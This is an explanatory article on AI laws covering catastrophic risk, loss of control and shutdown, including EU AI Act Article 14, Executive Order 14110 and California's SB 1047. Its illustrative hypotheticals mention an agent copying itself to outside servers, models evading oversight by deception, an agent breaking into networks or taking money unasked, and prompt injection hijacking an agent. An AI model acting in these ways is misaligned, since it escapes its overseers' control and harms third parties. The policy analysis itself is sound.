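# Catastrophic-risk, alignment and shutdown provisions in AI laws and regulations

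## The terms and legal tools these laws rely on

Since 2021, legislators in Europe, the United States and Asia have written rules meant to keep AI systems from killing large numbers of people, causing very large damage or escaping human control. Most of these rules apply only to the most capable general-purpose AI models. General-purpose AI means systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, that can do many kinds of task. Some of the rules are in force, and others have a future start date. A governor vetoed one well-known bill, a president revoked an executive order, and many texts remain proposals. These texts share technical terms and a fairly small set of legal tools.

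### From training run to release

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images or code, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

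Inference means running a finished model. The computer combines a request with the model's weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. A developer can let the model use extra computation to work through intermediate steps on a hard request, which often improves the answer. The developer can also add software that gives the model a web browser, a memory and permission to run code. A model that uses such software to act over many steps towards a goal is an AI agent.

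Developers may use a model internally, for example to write code or run experiments, long before they release it to the public. Outsiders know little about this internal use. Developers release models in two main ways. In a hosted release, the weights stay on machines run by the developer or a cloud company, and customers send requests over the internet. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights.

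Legislators can regulate a model in different ways at each stage. A large training run is slow, expensive and visible to whoever supplies the chips, so a law can require notice of it, or security around it, before the model exists. The operator of a hosted model can still withdraw it, repair it or cut off a customer after release, and an official can order the operator to do so. Once copies of open weights circulate, nobody can recall them all, and users can strip out the safeguards, so a rule on open weights has to take effect before the first download. Theft of the weights has much the same result, which is why most of these laws contain security duties. Drafters most easily miss internal use, because a duty that begins at "release" leaves a developer free to run an untested model on its own network for months.

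### Alignment, loss of control and misuse

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend, but developers and users can want different things. A model that helps a customer design a nerve agent does what its user intends, against its developer's intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the word can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If a statute required an "aligned" model without specifying whose intentions count, a court would have to decide without guidance from the text.

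Loss of control has no settled definition either, and the differences affect which incidents count. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two of the best-known definitions. The EU's AI Act is in force, and its voluntary code of practice covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The international report uses the term only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If an agent copied itself to outside servers and engineers needed four days to find and delete the copies, the episode would fit the code's definition but not the report's.

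Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, reviewed the competing definitions of loss of control and proposed sorting events by their severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm, and people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. They concede that the boundaries are inexact, but the scale helps in reading statutes. A duty to report incidents makes most sense near the bottom of the scale, where early warnings appear. A power to suspend a model needs a higher trigger, because minor faults would otherwise give officials frequent grounds to use it.

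Misalignment is only one way to lose control of an AI system. Stix and colleagues argue that a plain malfunction could also start a severe event, so solving the alignment problem would still leave some risk. Barrett and colleagues add that the parts of a system may each work as designed but produce a hazard in combination. They also describe a passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A law that requires tests for deceptive or power-seeking behaviour therefore addresses only part of the problem. Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe cases are. Some consider them implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome.

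In misuse, a person intends harm and uses the model for knowledge or labour. Developers work against misuse by training models to refuse certain requests, screening customers and guarding the weights. Harmful conduct by the system itself is harm that nobody requested, as when an agent told to test one company's network breaks into another's. Refusals and customer screening do little to prevent this. The useful measures are tests of the model's behaviour, narrow permissions, monitoring and a working means of shutdown. Some cases fall between the two. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger who intends harm hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them against its user's wishes.

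### The five parts of a provision

Nearly all provisions on catastrophic risk specify the same five things: which models and developers the rule covers, what harm counts, how the harm must arise, what the developer must do, and what follows a breach. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives drafters a similar list of risks, models, metrics, thresholds and requirements. Three of its five items concern coverage. It has no separate items for how the harm arises or what follows a breach, though both matter a great deal once a text becomes law.

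An invented provision shows the parts at work:

> A developer must test a general-purpose model before releasing it if the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The test must establish whether the model could cause 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single event, either by helping a person make a biological weapon or by acting without meaningful human oversight. The developer must publish a summary of the results. The attorney general may seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

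A developer is covered only if it meets two conditions. A start-up with ample investment but no sales could train the same model as a covered developer and have no obligations.

The rule applies only if a single event causes at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It therefore doesn't cover a model that contributes to 200 deaths in 200 separate incidents.

The harm must occur in one of the two ways listed in the law. If a criminal used the model to write malicious code, directed the attack at every step, and disabled a hospital network, killing 60 patients, the harm would be large enough. But the developer would have had no duty to test for such an attack, because it involved no biological weapon and a human supervised the model throughout.

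The developer must test the model and publish the results, but the model does not have to pass. A company can publish alarming results, release the model the next day and still comply. The duty begins at release, so a company can use the model internally for as long as it likes without testing it.

A company breaches the law by failing to test or failing to publish, and the penalty for that failure is the same whether or not a disaster follows. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which gives victims no right to sue and nobody the power to halt the model. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is about 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

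Small changes in wording can greatly change what a law requires. Adding "or using it internally" after "releasing it" makes the test due earlier, possibly by months. Adding "and may not release a model that fails" turns a disclosure rule into a conditional prohibition, so someone must decide what counts as failing.

### What training compute and revenue measure

Most of these laws identify covered models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, it would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 operations, the usual threshold in US texts. The EU's rules, which are in force, presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations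 poses systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

The argument for this yardstick rests mostly on convenience. Within a given method, more computation has reliably produced lower error rates, which tend to bring greater capability. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets. A developer that cuts its compute to avoid the law will generally get a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, which keeps university groups and small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated, on optimistic assumptions, that 10^26 operations would cost roughly $70 million in rented chips. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers keep such thresholds despite reasonable criticism mainly because the thresholds make it easy to identify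 models that may need attention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that imperfect proxies are also easier to explain and more predictable for companies.

Compute is a poor measure of risk. It predicts error, error predicts capability, and capability predicts danger, but each of these relationships is loose. The relationship between compute and risk also weakens over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, it would take about 10^25 in two years at the slow end of that range and about 3 × 10^22 at the fast end. A threshold fixed at today's level would miss it in either case. The estimates also vary too widely for a legislature to schedule reductions in the threshold.

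Developers can also make models more capable by means other than a large training run. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. Further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which also quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker calling fixed thresholds shortsighted. Capability can also come from inference, the computation done when a model is used. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the main threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to inference. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. He reports no measurements behind these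 illustrative figures, but the direction is well supported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that, since January 2025, improvements had come increasingly from post-training and inference.

That finding weakens part of the 2024 defence. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually used so little, and they expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. The finding does less damage to their main conclusion, that thresholds should serve only as a first filter, with tests of the model itself then used to decide what safeguards it needs. Ansari likewise keeps compute as a preliminary screen. The serious disagreement is over laws that rely on the threshold alone, so that the developer of a model below it has no obligations, whatever the model can do. One remedy is to let officials designate smaller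 models, as the EU's AI Office can. Thresholds may need to rise as well as fall, because cheaper chips allow more developers, including smaller ones, to exceed a fixed threshold.

Revenue thresholds measure whether a company can afford compliance staff, auditors and lawyers, and accountants can verify the figure. They don't measure anything about the model. A new laboratory may have billions in investment but no sales, while a large retailer with a harmless model may have enormous sales. Several US texts apply only when both compute and revenue are high, which spares small firms the compliance burden but also exempts any dangerous model they build.

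### The legal tools, from lightest to heaviest

Disclosure is the lightest tool. The developer publishes a frontier AI framework, which states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and is usually allowed to redact trade secrets. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 by the Washington policy institute CSIS, found this duty in all nine. Incident reporting goes further by requiring the developer to tell the authorities about particular events, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on the text and the danger. A narrow legal definition of an incident can exclude the near misses that would be most instructive.

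In an independent audit, an outside body checks the developer's account so that the public doesn't have to rely on the developer alone. Auditors may check only whether the company followed its own framework, or they may judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Judging the safeguards is far harder, but a company with a weak framework could pass the first kind of audit every year.

A duty of care holds developers to a general standard, such as reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and a court decides whether they met it. The standard covers dangers that the law's drafters did not foresee, but it leaves developers unsure in advance how much care is enough, and the court may rule only after the harm has occurred.

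A shutdown-capability requirement obliges the developer to build and maintain the technical means to stop a model or cut off access to it. This duty is separate from any order to use those means, and neither the duty nor the order covers copies of the weights that other people hold. A suspension order is a command from an official or a court to halt a model's development, release or use. The government must act to impose one, and normally must show grounds.

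Under a licensing requirement, a developer must get an authority's approval before training or releasing a covered model. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. A ban prohibits the activity outright, either permanently or until some condition is met, such as proof that the system is safe.

The order is approximate, because a licence that officials grant to every applicant burdens a company less than a duty of care with unlimited damages. Among the US state bills, though, CSIS found that the most burdensome approaches had failed while more moderate ones became law.

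Federal law can override state law, including a state's choice of legal tool. This is called preemption. Congress can displace all state rules on a subject, or it can set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force, which is known as "floor" preemption.

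## The first provisions, 2021 to 2023

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted the risks of specific uses of AI into four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no one specific use because the same model can draft a letter, write malware and explain virology. It also had no compute threshold or casualty figure.

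Most of the duties applied to high-risk systems. Under the draft attached to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, a system was high-risk if it was a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU law already required an outside body to check, as with some medical devices. It was also high-risk if its use appeared on a list covering eight areas, including policing, recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The Commission could add uses later, but only within those eight areas. When deciding whether to add one, it had to consider how many people the system could harm and how easily the harm could be reversed. Both factors matter for catastrophic risk, but the Commission would never have applied them to a general chatbot, because its developer doesn't intend it for any of the eight areas in particular.

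The draft's testing rules also depended on intended purpose, and required developers to show only that a high-risk system performed consistently for that purpose. This was reasonable for the narrow software of 2021, since a program that ranked job applicants could do little else. A company making the same tool today might well build it on a general-purpose model, and testing how well it ranks applicants would not show whether the model could provide information about nerve agents.

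### Article 14 and the "stop" button

Article 14 of the Act, which covers human oversight in both the draft and the final text, contains a limited shutdown requirement. The requirement has been enacted but does not yet apply.

The article divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must also enable the deployer's overseers to understand the system well enough to monitor it, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The overseers must also be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

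The person who must be able to stop the system is therefore someone on the user's side, such as a recruiter or an engineer in a water company's control room. Article 14 doesn't give regulators this ability or require the provider to keep a remote switch.

Under Article 14, stopping a system means interrupting its operation so that it halts in a safe state. If software controls the pumps of a water network, cutting its power might leave a valve open, so a safe halt could mean returning the pumps to manual control. The article doesn't require anyone to delete the weights, recall copies or cut off other customers who use the same software.

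The duty is also flexible. Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider can leave some measures for the deployer to carry out. The 2021 draft required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, but the enacted text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones, which is more realistic for large neural networks. Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, where the danger is wrongful arrest rather than mass casualties. Two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

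Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, not to general-purpose models on their own, which the Act treats separately. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the article on scope lists AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately as things a company may place on the market. For example, if a software firm licenses a model and builds a tool that decides which emergency callers get an ambulance first, the tool is high-risk, the firm is its provider, and a dispatcher must be able to stop it. Stopping the tool in her control room would not stop the model from serving other users. If the model's developer were running it internally and it began copying itself to outside servers, Article 14 would not apply, because nobody would have put a high-risk system into service. The EU later added separate rules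 for general-purpose models.

Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect six days before that date, postponed it. Under the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), Article 14 will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The Omnibus's preamble attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision, which had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

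A system already on the market before the relevant date has to meet the requirement only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so an employer could keep using a recruitment tool released in November 2027 for years without a stop procedure. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The Omnibus also removed machinery, where stop buttons are most familiar, from the products that the high-risk rules cover directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

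National authorities will enforce Article 14 for most systems, and the Commission's AI Office will do so for some. The Omnibus lets the AI Office inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and order it to comply. If a company fails to carry out such an order, the office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover.

### Licensing and the Bletchley Declaration

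In September 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline called *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. They proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue.

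The outline was a statement of principles and never had legal force. It didn't set a compute threshold or define the harm that would justify refusing a licence. These would have been the hardest parts of a bill to draft. Members of Congress returned to licensing in bills in 2025 and 2026.

On 1 November 2023, at a summit in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. It warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. It singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned problems of control that arise when a model doesn't follow human intent. The declaration was not binding and set up no regulator. Together with the senators' outline, it shows that concern about catastrophic harm had reached both US parties and some rival governments by the end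 of 2023. It is weaker evidence of what parliaments would have voted for, because governments signed it.

### Executive Order 14110

Two days before the declaration, on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

An executive order directs federal agencies using only powers the president already has. To require reports on AI models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence and collect information from companies. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to do so.

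A dual-use foundation model was a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. It also had to perform at a high level on tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
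- finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically, for powerful attacks on many kinds of target;
- evading human control or oversight by deception or concealment.

The third example meant the definition covered loss of control as well as misuse. A model could also meet the definition even if it had safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities. That was sensible, because such safeguards sometimes fail.

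Nobody can tell whether a model fits such a definition without testing it. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to write technical conditions, and it set numerical thresholds to apply until the department did so. The main threshold covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached in October 2023. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models are often much smaller than chatbots, but a small one might still help someone design a more dangerous virus.

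Unlike the main threshold, the lower one affected university groups. Heim and Koessler's cost estimate implies that 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which many laboratories could afford.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, whether or not they trained models. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. A cluster of that capacity, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Reports of the clusters' locations and computing power would have helped officials notice a large training run that a developer had failed to declare.

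Model developers had to report their training plans, the physical and digital security around training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, on software vulnerabilities, on the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy itself. This interim requirement covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-copying would have had no result to report.

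The reporting provisions gave nobody the power to stop a model. They didn't require approval before training or release, set a standard that a model had to pass, or require developers to build a means of shutdown. If a report had alarmed officials, they could have warned the company or looked for authority to act under another law. The information was still useful because it could give officials a reason to look for that authority.

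The order's cloud computing provisions came closer to a prohibition. They directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs and to bar foreign resellers that didn't supply the same information. These provisions rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Their stated target was malicious foreign hackers, and they gave officials no way to halt an American company's model.

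### The reporting rule and the revocation

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports routine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have added them to the department's existing regulations on industrial surveys. Companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Hinckley Allen, another law firm, noted in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* that a company that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties. These penalties would not have applied to releasing a dangerous model. The bureau expected the rule to affect only a few well-resourced technology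 companies.

Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months, but the bureau had not issued one when Biden left office. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. The revocation was one item in a longer list, section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the notes to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of the federal code. Another Trump order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, directed three White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

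The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect the reports, which was the main basis for the proposed rule. It did not repeal the Defense Production Act, which only Congress can repeal.

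## California's SB 1047 and its shutdown requirement, 2024

While the US Commerce Department was preparing its reporting rule, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed a California bill that went much further. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

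SB 1047 could have had a national effect because it would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", its term for frontier models. To be covered, a model had to have been trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, a model could have passed the compute threshold without being covered, because training would not have reached $100 million until about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

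*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in June, put the most advanced models then in use at roughly a tenth of the compute threshold.

The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. Below that level the original developer stayed responsible, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047*. In June the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model would stay safe after others had trained it that much further. It cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), begin to change a model's behaviour. GPT-4 was originally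 trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures.

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Neither body could have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. If a dangerous model cost $60 million to train, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to bring it under the law.

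The developer's duties concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined by four routes:

- someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- a model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them, and the attacks cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- a model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
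- some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs, of comparable severity.

The bill set no numerical threshold for "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 15 deaths were enough. The cyberattack route covered attacks that a person directed using the model's instructions, as well as attacks the model carried out autonomously. The third route covered loss of control. If an agent had taken $600 million from bank accounts without being asked to, the loss would have counted even if no one died.

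The definition excluded harm from a model repeating information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, harm from other software to which the model had not materially contributed, and harm that the developer's own acts had not caused or materially enabled.

### What "full shutdown" meant

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model, a covered model controlled by a developer, and all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

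Cessation of operation meant stopping the computation, so the developer could keep the weights and restart the model later. Because the definition included training, the shutdown capability had to exist from the first day of a training run, months before the company had a product to withdraw. The definition also covered a finished model used only by the company's own staff, because it did not depend on release. The bill did not define "promptly".

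Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with new tools or other changes, and copies combined with other software. If a company ran one model inside a chatbot, a coding agent and a hundred customers' products, all on its own servers, it had to be able to stop all of them. Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations yet cost more than $10 million, which would leave out nearly all ordinary fine-tuning. This looks like a drafting error. An unsigned guide to the bill, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, treated any modified version as a derivative, and a court might have reached the same result by treating the fine-tuned copy as a covered model in its own right.

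The most important words in the shutdown requirement were "controlled by a developer", and the bill did not define control. The phrase clearly excluded open weights that strangers had downloaded, stolen weights, and any copy that an agent had made of itself on someone else's servers, although people would most want a shutdown in that last case. Contracts would have raised harder questions. If a bank ran a model on its own computers under a licence that the developer could revoke, the developer could withdraw permission but might have no technical means of stopping the program. The text did not settle whether that amounted to control.

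The bill also required cloud companies operating very large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate models. It set the same capacity threshold for clusters as Biden's order. The requirement applied only to customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a stolen copy of a model takes far less, so a thief could have rented machines without triggering the requirement.

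A developer carrying out a shutdown had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid that the model helped to balance. But it did not have to arrange a fallback in advance or, as under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, bring the system to a safe state.

SB 1047 would have required each developer to describe in its safety protocol the conditions under which it would enact a full shutdown. The developer would also have had to implement the protocol as written, so ignoring its own conditions would have broken the law. The bill gave no official the power to carry out a shutdown and specified no event that would force a developer to do so. A developer could have chosen narrow conditions, although the attorney general might then have argued that it had failed to take reasonable care.

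Amendments narrowed the shutdown requirement in stages to copies controlled by a developer. An earlier version covered all copies on machines in the custody, control or possession of the developer or of a cluster operator. It exempted models obtained under a licence not granted "on a discretionary basis", meaning the standard public licences that come with open weights. In June the committee replaced this with a three-part list, explaining that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware rather than the model. The list limited derivatives to those the developer controlled but put no such limit on "a covered model". The final text added "controlled by a developer" there too.

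### The safety protocol and the bar on release

The bill required the developer to write a safety and security protocol, its version of a frontier AI framework, before training. The protocol had to set out protections against critical harm, describe a testing procedure and explain how the tests accounted for later modifications, including the possibility that someone would use the model to build another dangerous one. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

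The bill required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm before offering the model to others or using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to record the tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to that model. The bill had no separate alignment requirement, so a developer would have examined deceptive or power-seeking behaviour only as a possible source of critical harm.

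Reasonable care, an old standard from negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The bill directed courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. One careful company would have made it harder for the others to defend weak protocols, but if every company's protocol was weak, each could have cited the others' in its defense.

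The bill would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and compliance. For instance, a company could not have used such a model to write its software while working on the safeguards. Many later texts do not restrict internal use in this way. The developer would have judged the risk first, without needing anyone's permission, and a court could have reviewed that judgement later. The bill gave no probability at which a risk became unreasonable, so the answer would have depended on the case.

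From January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to get a yearly independent audit of its compliance with all these duties and to publish a redacted report. This is more demanding than a check on whether a company follows its own framework, because the auditor would also have had to assess whether the developer took reasonable care. The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until January 2027, so the first audits would have gone ahead without them.

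The bill required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. A safety incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, theft or escape of the weights, critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use to cause or enable critical harm. The bill also protected staff from retaliation if they reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, even if their employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill to cover.

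### Enforcement and the August amendments

The attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these rules. If a breach caused death, injury or harm to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 per cent for later breaches. If the compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalty was $10 million for the first breach and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. If a breach caused no harm or imminent threat, an injunction was the main remedy.

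The enforcement section was harsher before 15 August, when Wiener accepted a large set of amendments. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) listed full shutdown and deletion of the model among the orders a court could make. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, noted in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the new text no longer named either remedy. A judge might still have ordered a shutdown under the general power to grant injunctions, but the bill would have given less guidance on when to do so.

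The amendments also removed:

- a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, whose main tasks went to the Government Operations Agency;
- the penalty of perjury for false statements of compliance, the bill's only criminal sanction;
- civil penalties for breaches that caused neither harm nor an imminent threat;
- a duty to specify tests in detail before training;
- a requirement that developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices.

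The amended bill would require developers to take "reasonable care" not to produce a dangerous model, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they would not. It also added a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

Anthropic (2024), which had proposed many of the changes, told Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that the bill had improved but still had substantial problems.

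### The objections and the replies

The shutdown requirement alarmed people who publish open-weight models. Writing for a coalition of trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce said in June that developers could not build in a full shutdown and still release their models openly. The committee replied that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch that users couldn't remove. The final wording supports this, since it required shutdown only for copies the developer controlled. But developers also had to take reasonable care that derivatives, including copies whose safeguards users had removed, did not pose an unreasonable risk. For a model capable enough to help make a biological weapon, the bar on releasing models that posed such a risk might well have meant keeping the weights private. That would have been a real restriction on open release, though supporters could call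 it the purpose of the bill.

The California Chamber also objected to holding developers liable for other people's misuse, and argued that the user who intended the harm should be liable instead. Calvin answered that a developer would be responsible only if its model had caused or materially enabled the harm. If an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer would not be liable. If a model assembled scattered virology papers into a usable recipe for a weapon, the exception for public information would not protect the developer, because an ordinary person could not have done the same. This answers only part of the objection, since the bill did make developers liable for some crimes that they neither intended nor committed. The argument for doing so is that the developer is often the only party able to prevent the harm, and a terrorist can't pay for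 the damage afterwards.

Other critics thought the danger too speculative. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng wanted rules aimed at known abuses such as deepfake pornography. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill as the "bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, citing severe risks from the next generation of models. Neither side could cite tests of a covered model, because no such model was publicly known. The bill's testing duties would have produced some of the missing evidence, which counts in its favour, but they would have cost money even if the models had turned out to be harmless.

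The last dispute was over regulating models by size. The California Chamber complained that the bill regulated the technology rather than its high-risk applications, and the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, predicted that it would entrench the largest developers. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, Wiener defended the focus on large models because it placed the burden on companies with the resources to carry it. In his office's release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, he also called the bill a "light touch" measure that wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised. These arguments address the worry about start-ups better than the complaint that size is a poor guide to danger.

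### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day, leaving Newsom a month to decide whether to sign it.

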